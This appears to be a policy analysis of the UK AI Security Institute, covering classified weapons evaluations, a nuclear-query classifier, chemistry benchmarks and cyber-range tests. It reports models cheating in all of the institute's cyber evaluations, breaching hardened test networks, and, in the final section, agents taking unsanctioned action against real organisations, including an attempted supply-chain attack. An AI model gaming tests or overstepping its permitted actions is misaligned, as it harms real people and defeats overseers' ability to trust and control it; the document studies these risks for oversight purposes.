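Of the answers, 88.5% were refusals or too generic for a fraudster to act on. The models gave more help when requests came with innocent excuses than when they were openly malicious. The large difference between the columns in the first row suggests that safeguards prevented much of the help the models could have given. This is a concern for open-weight models because users can try to train the safeguards away.

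Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave "relatively minimal uplift" unless someone put serious effort into getting round the safeguards. That is a fair reading of their data, but the test did not push the models hard. The jailbreaks were simple, and the questions were fixed in advance, so the simulated criminal could not adapt to an answer. The study also covers only text, so it provides little evidence about fake audio, video and images, which come first on the institute's own list of worries about crime, or about agents that could run scams without supervision, which are also on the list.

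The police and officials in this study supplied expertise, much as GCHQ's director did in 2023. The institute's staff, who include all eight authors, designed and ran the tests. For security reasons, the paper leaves out the detailed mapping of how criminals might use AI at each stage, but it gives the method and overall results, so outsiders can judge this partnership better than any of the institute's others with the security side of government.

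### The move to the centre of government

Until July 2026 the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 21 July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had a minister announce its move in a written statement to Parliament. The changes were to take practical effect that day "where possible" (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*).

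It is slightly unclear exactly where the institute moved. *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet from the following day, transfers it to "the Cabinet Office", the department that coordinates the rest of government. But that sentence appears under the heading of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which contains the prime minister's own staff, "core Cabinet Office functions" and a new AI Taskforce (unrelated to Hogarth's). It is therefore reasonable to place the institute in the new office, though the fact sheet does not say so explicitly. At the end of November, the institute's website still named the abolished science department as its parent body.

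The government moved the institute together with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services. It justified the changes by the "urgency" of transforming those services and did not list security as a reason. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found it "hard to see the reason" for dismantling the science department, although the think tank's chief executive had welcomed the new office for the prime minister as long overdue.

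The move adds little to the prime minister's access to the institute, because Burnham's predecessors could already hear from it whenever they wanted. Hogarth had reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary since 2023. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce.

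The science secretary is no longer in the reporting chain. Howse and Figueiredo (2026) report in *UK's AI strategy gains prominence with minister now at center of government* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now has posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. In a speech that October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) linked his new seat at the cabinet table to the duty to keep the country safe. The Cabinet Office has also long housed the National Security Secretariat, the staff who coordinate defence and intelligence policy for the prime minister. A worrying test result now has a shorter route to those staff, but there is no public information on whether such results reach them more often than before.

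In a letter of 29 November 2026, the institute's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day he read two passages aloud to a committee of senior MPs, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He had asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon and would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The public learned of the warning within a day only because the prime minister chose to disclose it.

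MPs have found it harder to reach the institute themselves. In September the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later. A summer reorganisation may explain the delay. But the science committee was the natural one to question the institute while it was part of the science department, and no committee has as obvious a claim to do so now that it works for the prime minister.

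### Was the focus always on security?

In the announcement of the institute's name change, Hogarth said that its focus "from the start has been on security", and Kyle said that its work "won't change". The same announcement promised that national security and protection from crime would become founding principles of British AI policy "from today", so the three statements can't all be literally true.

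The 2023 progress report supports Hogarth on the main point. His first examples were hacking and biological threats, and almost half of his advisers worked in national security. The institute's early tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic also covered these risks.

But some plans in the same report do not fit well with the claim that the institute was only ever about security. Hogarth brought in two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. He put a doctor on the board to speak about the use of AI in places such as surgeries. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* gives the institute's three original priorities as evaluating advanced models, basic research on AI safety, and exchanging information. All three could include security work but are not limited to it. In 2025 Kyle explicitly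 took bias and freedom of speech off the agenda, which suggests that it had previously covered more than security.

The institute's work since then has also been broader than its new name, the AI Security Institute, suggests. It published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and in October 2026 its home page still featured the study beside a comparison of models' hacking skills. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. A spy or a fraudster could exploit a persuasive or dishonest chatbot, but both projects would have fitted just as well under "safety".

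The clearest case is loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. It need not involve a foreign state or criminal. Kyle's letter of February 2025 still covered it, warning that risks could come "from the models themselves". By the time of the directors' letter to Burnham, it had become the main subject. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as finding "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

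Hogarth was right that security had been central to the institute's work since 2023, but he overstated how exclusively the institute had focused on it. The biggest additions in 2025 were in work on crime, and the biggest loss was in work on social issues. Research on whether humans can control AI continued through the change of name.

### One institute with partners around it

The American memorandum of 2024 divided classified testing among several agencies. British ministers kept one institute at the centre, described the defence laboratory, the intelligence agencies and the police as its partners, and announced no similar division. GCHQ may well run its own secret tests, but the published British arrangement does not depend on them.

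The British institute is large enough to do much of the testing with its own technical staff and turn to others only for knowledge it lacks. The American institute has far less money and would struggle to do the same even if its mandate allowed it.

The British design makes results easier to combine. An American official who wants to know everything the government has learned about a model may have to collect findings from the institute, the NSA and the Energy Department, each with its own secrecy rules. In Britain, one team can compare a model's skill at chemistry with its skill at hacking and its tendency to disobey, and write to the prime minister about all three. Security clearances are still an obstacle, but they may be easier to deal with between colleagues on a joint project than between departments.

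Because Britain relies on one institute, it had no second official tester with a publicly known agreement to turn to when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1. In the United States, Anthropic works with both the civilian institute and the nuclear agency. However, on 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the British institute's scientists were testing the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The Cabinet Office did not name the models or explain how the US Government had helped.

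The American system is easier to check on paper. Section 3.3 named agencies, set deadlines and required reports, so an outsider could ask whether the NSA had met its deadline. The British partnerships are set out in press releases, a minister's letter and a few job advertisements. If Dstl contributed nothing for a year, or took over the chemistry tests, outsiders could not point to a published commitment that had been broken.

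## Classified evaluations: staff, premises and procedure

A classified evaluation is much like any other, apart from the legal restrictions. Evaluators obtain a model, ask it questions and mark the answers. The best-documented example is the NNSA's testing of Anthropic's Claude models on nuclear topics. Most of the public detail about it comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in making the partnership look successful.

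### Why some tests have to be secret

Tests of a chatbot's knowledge of nuclear weapons are secret because the marked answers are themselves weapons information. A chatbot's unmarked answers about weapon design mix textbook physics, guesses and mistakes, and most readers can't tell which is which. Once a warhead designer has marked the correct ones, the answers become a guide. Answers marked wrong are also informative, because they show readers which plausible ideas to rule out, so an agency has to protect the grades as carefully as the questions.

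In other tests, the sensitive part is the agency's knowledge of an adversary. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that a test of dangerous capabilities should measure how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. This requires testers to specify the actor, its existing abilities and the bottleneck the model might remove. They can use public sources to describe an imaginary amateur, but the best description of a particular foreign hacking unit's abilities probably comes from spying, and publishing it would show the unit how much the agency knew.

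A result can also guide an attacker. In June 2026 an unnamed American official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems. Finley (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that the model found some of them within hours. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests together. A list of those flaws would help any hostile service until they were repaired. Much of the reason for secrecy would then disappear, whereas a correct answer about weapon design stays dangerous.

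Secrecy also made it hard for the public to learn what Mythos had done. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a Senate hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official who spoke to the Associated Press was more cautious, saying that finding vulnerabilities within hours did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, Finley reports, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

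Tests on frightening subjects are not always classified. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is a safety report that a company publishes with a model) has more than ten pages on biological weapons, including scores, pass marks and Anthropic's doubts about its own methods. It covers nuclear and radiological risk in a single paragraph.

### From the agreement to the secure room

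A classified evaluation begins with a voluntary agreement between the agency and the developer. The public dates for the nuclear evaluation differ slightly. The system card dates the "formal partnership" to February 2024, but Anthropic said in November 2024 that the NNSA had been testing its models since April, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Perhaps the two sides signed in February and needed two months to prepare.

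The first phase was a pilot programme that ran until February 2025. The NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. The agency was still testing the second model months after its launch, so the pilot was not a safety check that the model had to pass before release.

After signing, the developer has to get the model to the testers. It can deliver a copy to government computers or offer access through a commercial cloud service that the government has approved for secrets. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces Amazon's position to a 2013 deal with the intelligence agencies, after which the company spent years building secure computing facilities for them. A developer without such a partner would have to find one or hand over its model's weights, which are probably its most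 valuable secret. Cloud contracts may therefore influence whose models get a classified test first, regardless of which models are most dangerous.

Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Troubleshooting is harder in such an environment. When a commercial customer has a problem with a model, the company's engineers can ask to see the conversation. If the conversation contains classified material, an engineer without clearance cannot read it, and an official has to describe the fault without quoting the conversation.

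The NNSA announced another secure computing system on 30 June (NNSA, 2026). This cloud environment, also built with Amazon, is for information that is both Secret and Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapon design, and connects the agency's laboratories, production plants and other sites. The NNSA plans to use it for engineering, simulation, data analysis and its part in the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme to speed up science with AI. The NNSA does not list testing companies' models among these uses, but the system would suit that work because experts at different laboratories could examine the same answers with the same tools.

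Testers and developers also have to settle which version of the model to test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the two civilian institutes versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with documents on how the safeguards worked and where they had failed before. The institutes could also see the live scores Anthropic's filters gave each exchange, and at critical times the teams were in touch every day. Anthropic's accounts of the nuclear work don't list what the NNSA received, so it is unclear whether that included a model with reduced safeguards.

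Testing a model without its safeguards shows what knowledge it contains, which matters if a foreign government steals the weights, while testing it with safeguards shows what an ordinary user can get out of it today.

### Questioning and grading

NNSA staff questioned Claude models in a secure environment for about a year before they and Anthropic began to develop safeguards together. They were looking for ways people might abuse the models, including for weapons development. An expert in conversation with a model can rephrase a question, follow up an incomplete answer, or notice that a vague reply contains a sound idea. But questioning by experts is slow, and two experts rarely ask the same things, so models are hard to compare. An automated question set makes comparison easier but misses whatever its writers did not think of. The 2024 memorandum therefore directed the Department of Energy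 to develop both kinds of test. Public accounts of the NNSA pilot mention only the human questioning.

Question sets also become less informative as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many of the tasks no longer gave useful information about models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risk. The same problem should affect any fixed set of questions, including those on other subjects. The maintainers of a public benchmark can ask the whole field for harder questions, but only people cleared to know the answers can write questions about nuclear weapons. Those people already work full-time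 on maintaining the stockpile.

Graders then have to judge whether each answer is correct, whether it is already public, and whether it helps with the difficult part of the work. CSIS suggests looking for a change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. A physicist with access to real designs can check correctness fairly directly, but experts are likely to disagree about how much an answer would help a particular group, because that is more a matter of opinion.

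Human grading can be unreliable even in unclassified tests. For one set of 33 questions on biological weapons, outside experts graded Claude's answers using a separate marking guide for each question, but Anthropic still reported "low scoring reliability due to human grading". Anthropic publishes no results from the nuclear evaluations, so readers cannot tell how consistently the NNSA's experts mark.

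The last step is the report back to the developer. Anthropic's system card states that the NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations itself, so it relies heavily on that summary to judge the nuclear risk from its models. In 2024 the company planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests, but it did not make the findings public.

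### The nuclear classifier

The NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency based the list on what its staff had learned from the testing, and wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier that it announced in August 2025.

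The NNSA had classified knowledge to protect and Anthropic had its users' private conversations, so they tested the classifier with synthetic prompts, which are invented examples of what a user might type. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from examples the NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. NNSA staff checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the system, and they repeated the process.

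| | NNSA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | High-level metrics, guidance, risk indicators, example prompts | Access to Claude models, synthetic prompts, the classifier's results on them |
| Kept back | Detailed findings and classified weapons knowledge | Users' real conversations |

Anthropic reports that in the preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Every mistake was therefore a missed harmful query, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* says there were more than 300 prompts. If the published figures come from a set of about that size, it contained roughly 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones.

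Eighty harmless prompts are too few to estimate the false alarm rate with much confidence. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts could plausibly get a perfect score on 80. Even a much lower rate could cause trouble, because real attempts to get weapons help are rare. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were a real attempt, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, false alarms would outnumber correct ones by about ten to one. Anthropic also refined the classifier over repeated rounds of testing. If the reported scores come from prompts used in that process, they will somewhat overstate the classifier's accuracy.

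The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on real conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged some users who were only discussing current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but the red-teamers were using deliberately alarming prompts, and someone trying to hide their purpose would be harder to catch.

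At launch, Anthropic ran the classifier on only part of its traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. The company called it an experimental addition to its safeguards and offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

A political dispute later put the partnership at risk. Anthropic had raised concerns about how the armed forces would use its models, and in early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Salem (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the order could affect the nuclear work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that an appeals court upheld the label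 in September, with one judge dissenting.

It is unclear whether the NNSA kept testing Claude models throughout this period. The order evidently did not end all secret work with Anthropic, because the tests of Mythos on government systems became public in June. Still, an order meant to stop agencies from using a product can also stop them from checking whether it is dangerous, unless there is an exception for testing.

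### DualChem as an unclassified substitute

Many chemistry tests use no classified knowledge. DualChem, the benchmark that Scale AI made with the American institute, is a recent attempt to get useful national security information without it. It came out of a research agreement that the two signed in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry, Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop. Chemists wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). The institute and other government experts advised on the scope and the categories.

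The questions cover ordinary laboratory work such as designing, making and purifying molecules, and none is openly malicious. One example given to FedScoop was, roughly, how to synthesise a protein, which can produce a useful or harmful material.

The models Scale tested averaged about 50%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored around 32% alone and around 48% with a model's help. The human result is more informative because it measures how much a model helps a person. The assisted chemists did about as well as an average model on its own, which suggests that they mostly relied on the model's answers, though the two figures may not come from exactly the same questions.

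DualChem also exposes a fault in safeguards. Sehwag found only a weak connection between recognising a risk and refusing to answer, although one would expect models to refuse more often when a question carries high risk and little benefit. The models' danger ratings also matched the experts' ratings poorly. A developer can work on both problems without learning any secrets.

The benchmark cannot show how close a model would bring someone to a chemical weapon. The best model answered 67% of the questions correctly, but that score doesn't show whether the questions it missed cover the steps where a real attempt would fail. Someone with access to restricted knowledge would have to judge that, and Fenkell agrees that the government must interpret the results. Government experts may have used such knowledge when they advised on the categories, much as the NNSA put some of its knowledge into a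 list of indicators. If so, readers with clearance can learn more from DualChem's scores than other readers can.

An older and more limited test, WMDP-Chem, is completely public. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test's 408 multiple-choice questions, which cover knowledge adjacent to chemical weapons and leave out anything too sensitive to release. The software checks which of four answers a model assigns the highest probability, so the test does not measure whether the model would help someone in a real conversation.

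| | WMDP-Chem | DualChem | NNSA tests of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 408, public | 600, withheld from developers | Not disclosed |
| Knowledge behind the grading | Unclassified | Unclassified, with government advice on scope | Classified |
| Measures help to a person | No | Yes, on paper tasks | Not disclosed |
| Results | Public | Public | Not published |

A high score on written questions may also overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices, split into two nearly equal groups, attempted a series of biology tasks with real equipment. About four of those with a language model completed the whole series (5.2%), compared with about five of those with only the internet (6.6%). So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest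 benefit, and today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. But the difficulty of judging practical help from written answers also applies to classified tests. Even an expert who knows the classified material has to guess what a reader could do with a model's answer.

### Clearances and hiring

A classified evaluation needs people who understand the weapon or threat and people who can get the best performance out of a language model. Few people have both kinds of expertise. Weapons experts work mostly in government laboratories, while many model experts work at AI companies and universities. Requiring a clearance makes it harder to bring the two groups together.

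Time is one obstacle, since vetting and hiring can each take months. The NNSA started testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and Anthropic announced the next version in June. A researcher who applied for a job when testing began might not have started work before the model was out of date. In practice, an agency that needs a cleared tester quickly has to choose from laboratory staff, military personnel, contractors and others who already have a clearance, which favours knowledge of weapons over experience with AI.

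Classified work can also hold back an academic's career. Academics are judged on their publications, and they can't publish classified results, present them at a conference or let students check them. Some will accept that for a year or two out of public spirit or curiosity, but a young researcher who needs papers to get a permanent job has good reason to refuse, even if the vetting goes smoothly.

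American security clearances go almost entirely to citizens, so a foreign doctoral student at an American university has no realistic way into the classified work. The British institute also risks losing candidates when it gives a post access to Top Secret material, because that requires the more intrusive Developed Vetting.

Nationality can matter even when the test is unclassified. Finley reports that the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. While such an order is in force, a foreign scientist may lose access to a model.

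An institute can get round some of this by dividing the work. Uncleared engineers can prepare the model, write the software that runs the questions and practise on harmless ones. Cleared colleagues then run the secret set. But model failures are often technical. The software may cut answers short, or the model may fail to follow the required format. An engineer who would spot this at once isn't allowed to see the answers, so the weapons expert who reviews them may wrongly conclude that the model lacks knowledge of the subject.

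Developers could have some of their own staff cleared. In defending a 2026 deal to supply models to the federal government, OpenAI stated that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop", as quoted in mitú's *The United States government is mad*. That deal concerns the government's use of models, so it is only indirect evidence about testing. A cleared employee could read a worrying result in full and tell whether a proposed fix addressed it. But they could not explain the result to uncleared colleagues, and retraining a large model usually takes a team. Anthropic and the NNSA took the opposite approach with the classifier, bringing the information down to a level that ordinary staff could read.

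### Few graders and no second opinion

Having few qualified graders makes mistakes more likely and harder to notice. If two or three experts mark all the answers on one subject, a shared blind spot affects every result. They may be too strict because they find the whole subject alarming, or too lenient because steps that would stop a beginner seem easy to them. Nobody outside the cleared group can repeat a classified test and get a different answer, as someone eventually does with a surprising result in open science. Anthropic also runs no nuclear evaluations of its own to compare with the NNSA's findings.

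The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends bringing in outsiders who already hold clearances, from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the AI companies. The proposal concerns the hacking tests under EO 14409, but similar centres could check nuclear or chemical tests if they had the right experts. They would be much more independent of the developers than of the government, since federal agencies pay for their work. Even so, a second team could catch plain errors, but it would add some delay.

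An easier check would be for two weapons laboratories to grade the same answers separately. The NNSA could then publish how often they agreed, without releasing the questions, the answers or the scores. This would reveal nothing about bombs, and outsiders could see whether the grading was consistent, though not whether it was correct.

Speed is another problem. The NNSA spent about a year testing before it and Anthropic started work on the classifier, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 by the time they announced it. Some of that year presumably went on setting up a new kind of partnership, so later rounds may be faster. The memorandum's target of 30 days for a first evaluation was much closer to the pace at which companies release models.

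The hardest problem is fixing the model, because a developer may learn that it gives too much help with nuclear weapons without learning on which point. The developer could train the model to avoid the whole area, which would also make it less useful to physics students and reactor engineers. It could delay the release without knowing what would make the model safe. Or it could filter conversations, as Anthropic does, using indicators that the agency is able to share. But a filter does not remove the model's knowledge. It works only while conversations pass through the company's own systems, so it gives no protection once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

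## Joint work with national cyber security agencies

An AI institute and a security agency can study hacking together much more easily than they can study nuclear weapons. Testers can build a practice network from ordinary commercial software and publish how far a model got in breaking into it. Checking whether the model obtained the administrator's password, for example, does not require a security clearance.

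Cyber agencies want the results because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software, whether to exploit them or to fix them. At the launch of the NCSC's annual report in November 2026, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on most web servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Horne also warned that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws on a far larger scale.

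AI may not benefit attackers and defenders equally. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses very little if their AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital that lets an agent repair its live systems needs money, permission and a plan in case the ward computers stop working.

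The cyber agencies also know what real attackers are doing, and it is their job to warn the public. An AI institute can measure what a model could do to a company, but it does not receive the reports of break-ins that companies make to the NCSC.

### What the British institute measures and what the NCSC adds

The British institute's simplest test of hacking skill is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

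Researchers at the institute also estimate how long tasks would take a human expert, and find the longest ones that models can complete unaided. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute's most realistic tests use practice networks, known as cyber ranges.

These scores improve when testers let a model work for longer. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The AI Security Institute also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to check how a model reached its goal before trusting the score.

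The NCSC helps the institute design its ranges and has information about attackers that the ranges can't provide. In late November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining legitimate security-testing software with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Earlier that month, officials had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both observations can be true if attackers are mostly using AI to exploit old flaws faster.

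The institute often tests the strongest closed models with their safeguards off, which most criminals can't access. But it has found that two leading open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap stays about the same, the institute's results give the NCSC some idea of what ordinary attackers may be using half a year later.

A third body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), works on the security of AI systems themselves. Ministers announced it in November 2024 with £8.22 million of government money. Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, the AI institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The institute mostly studies what a model could do to somebody else's network, while LASR's researchers also study how an attacker could poison, deceive or steal a model that a bank or an army depends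 on. The two subjects overlap when one AI system attacks another, for example when an AI agent tricks another into handing over a password.

### The simulated company networks

In April 2026, Mythos Preview beat a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

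Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had beaten Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

The institute had already said it would need harder ranges with proper defences. It spent five months designing, building and securing one, called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has three separate sections, for the company's offices, its system administrators and its researchers. It also has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that blocks suspicious programs. The testers gave each model a computer with access to the network but no valid login. The model had to recover the password hash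 (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator in the research section.

On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models had done this in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened |
| Way in | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| First success | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs |
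| Median cost of a success | Not given | $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra; $429 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Human defenders | None | None |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, far less than a professional security tester charges for a day. The older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

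The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the public versions would not behave the same way. There was automated protection, but no human or AI security team to notice an intruder and remove it. A well-run company would probably notice an attacker whose activity was easy to detect for 15 hours.

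The institute had not planted a way into the range, but it left one by mistake. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a misconfigured router that let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had to break hardened systems once they got there, so the test is good evidence that they can do that, but much weaker evidence that they could have got in from the internet.

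The test also had smaller limitations. The testers had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. Attackers usually move through a Windows network by stealing these secrets. The software also lacked the latest patches, and the company had no cloud services, which is unusual now.

OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber security, its highest risk level, and the institute said the results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy tests something close to the second ability. It provides little evidence about the first, because it uses one small simulated network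 rather than many real systems.

The NCSC advised on this work. The institute consulted the agency when building its harder ranges, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture of Zero Energy. The American company SpecterOps helped with the construction, and the institute tested the models. Neither the builders nor the NCSC caught the problem with the router. By the usual measure of integration this is consultation, but it was useful, because a range is more convincing when people who defend real networks have examined it than when only its builders consider it secure.

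### From a test result to public advice

The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, in response to the institute's Zero Energy results on the day they came out. The NCSC must have known of the results beforehand, because an agency can hardly assess a technical result and write national advice within hours. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and applying patches within hours.

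The advice is sensible, but the test supports it only weakly. Because of the router mistake, Zero Energy was weakest as a test of the outer defences, the part the NCSC most wanted companies to shrink. The institute's result mainly made the warning more urgent. The NCSC's own incident data, which show attackers using AI on familiar weaknesses, are better evidence for the advice.

In April, AISI published its Mythos results and referred readers to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for companies with basic protections in place. It had also written a blog post with the NCSC on using AI for cyber defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists the uses the post covers: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

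Ministers then took the finding to company boards. Kendall and Jarvis's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) asked every business leader to discuss cyber risk at the next board meeting, get the Cyber Essentials certificate and sign up to the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to possible attacks. These were the same actions recommended for traditional threats, but Mythos had made them more urgent.

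Kendall and Jarvis's letter presented one of the institute's figures less precisely. They wrote that, by the institute's assessment, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every four months", compared with every eight months previously. The eight-month figure matches the institute's measured doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete unaided. This is narrower than general capability, and a company's risk does not double just because the tasks get twice as long. The estimate also varies between sources, and Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* gives the institute's figure as roughly five months. All the estimates point to fast growth, but a board member who read only the letter would think it could be measured more exactly than it can.

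Other authorities have passed the message on to the industries they oversee. The FCA, which regulates financial firms, joined the Bank of England and the Treasury in warning that current frontier models can do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. The NCSC has told organisations to expect a surge of software updates as AI exposes old faults. Its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) attributes this to "decades of technical debt", meaning repairs that software makers have put off for years.

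The government has also used the models on its own systems. The Cabinet Office reported in October 2026 that two pilots had helped identify and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that Narayan, the AI minister, also said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The speed of repair matters at least as much as the number of flaws found, because an intruder can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not fixed.

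### When the institute's own test went wrong

In August 2026 the institute itself needed help after AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The testers had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, to match the tools an attacker would have. The institute later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on).

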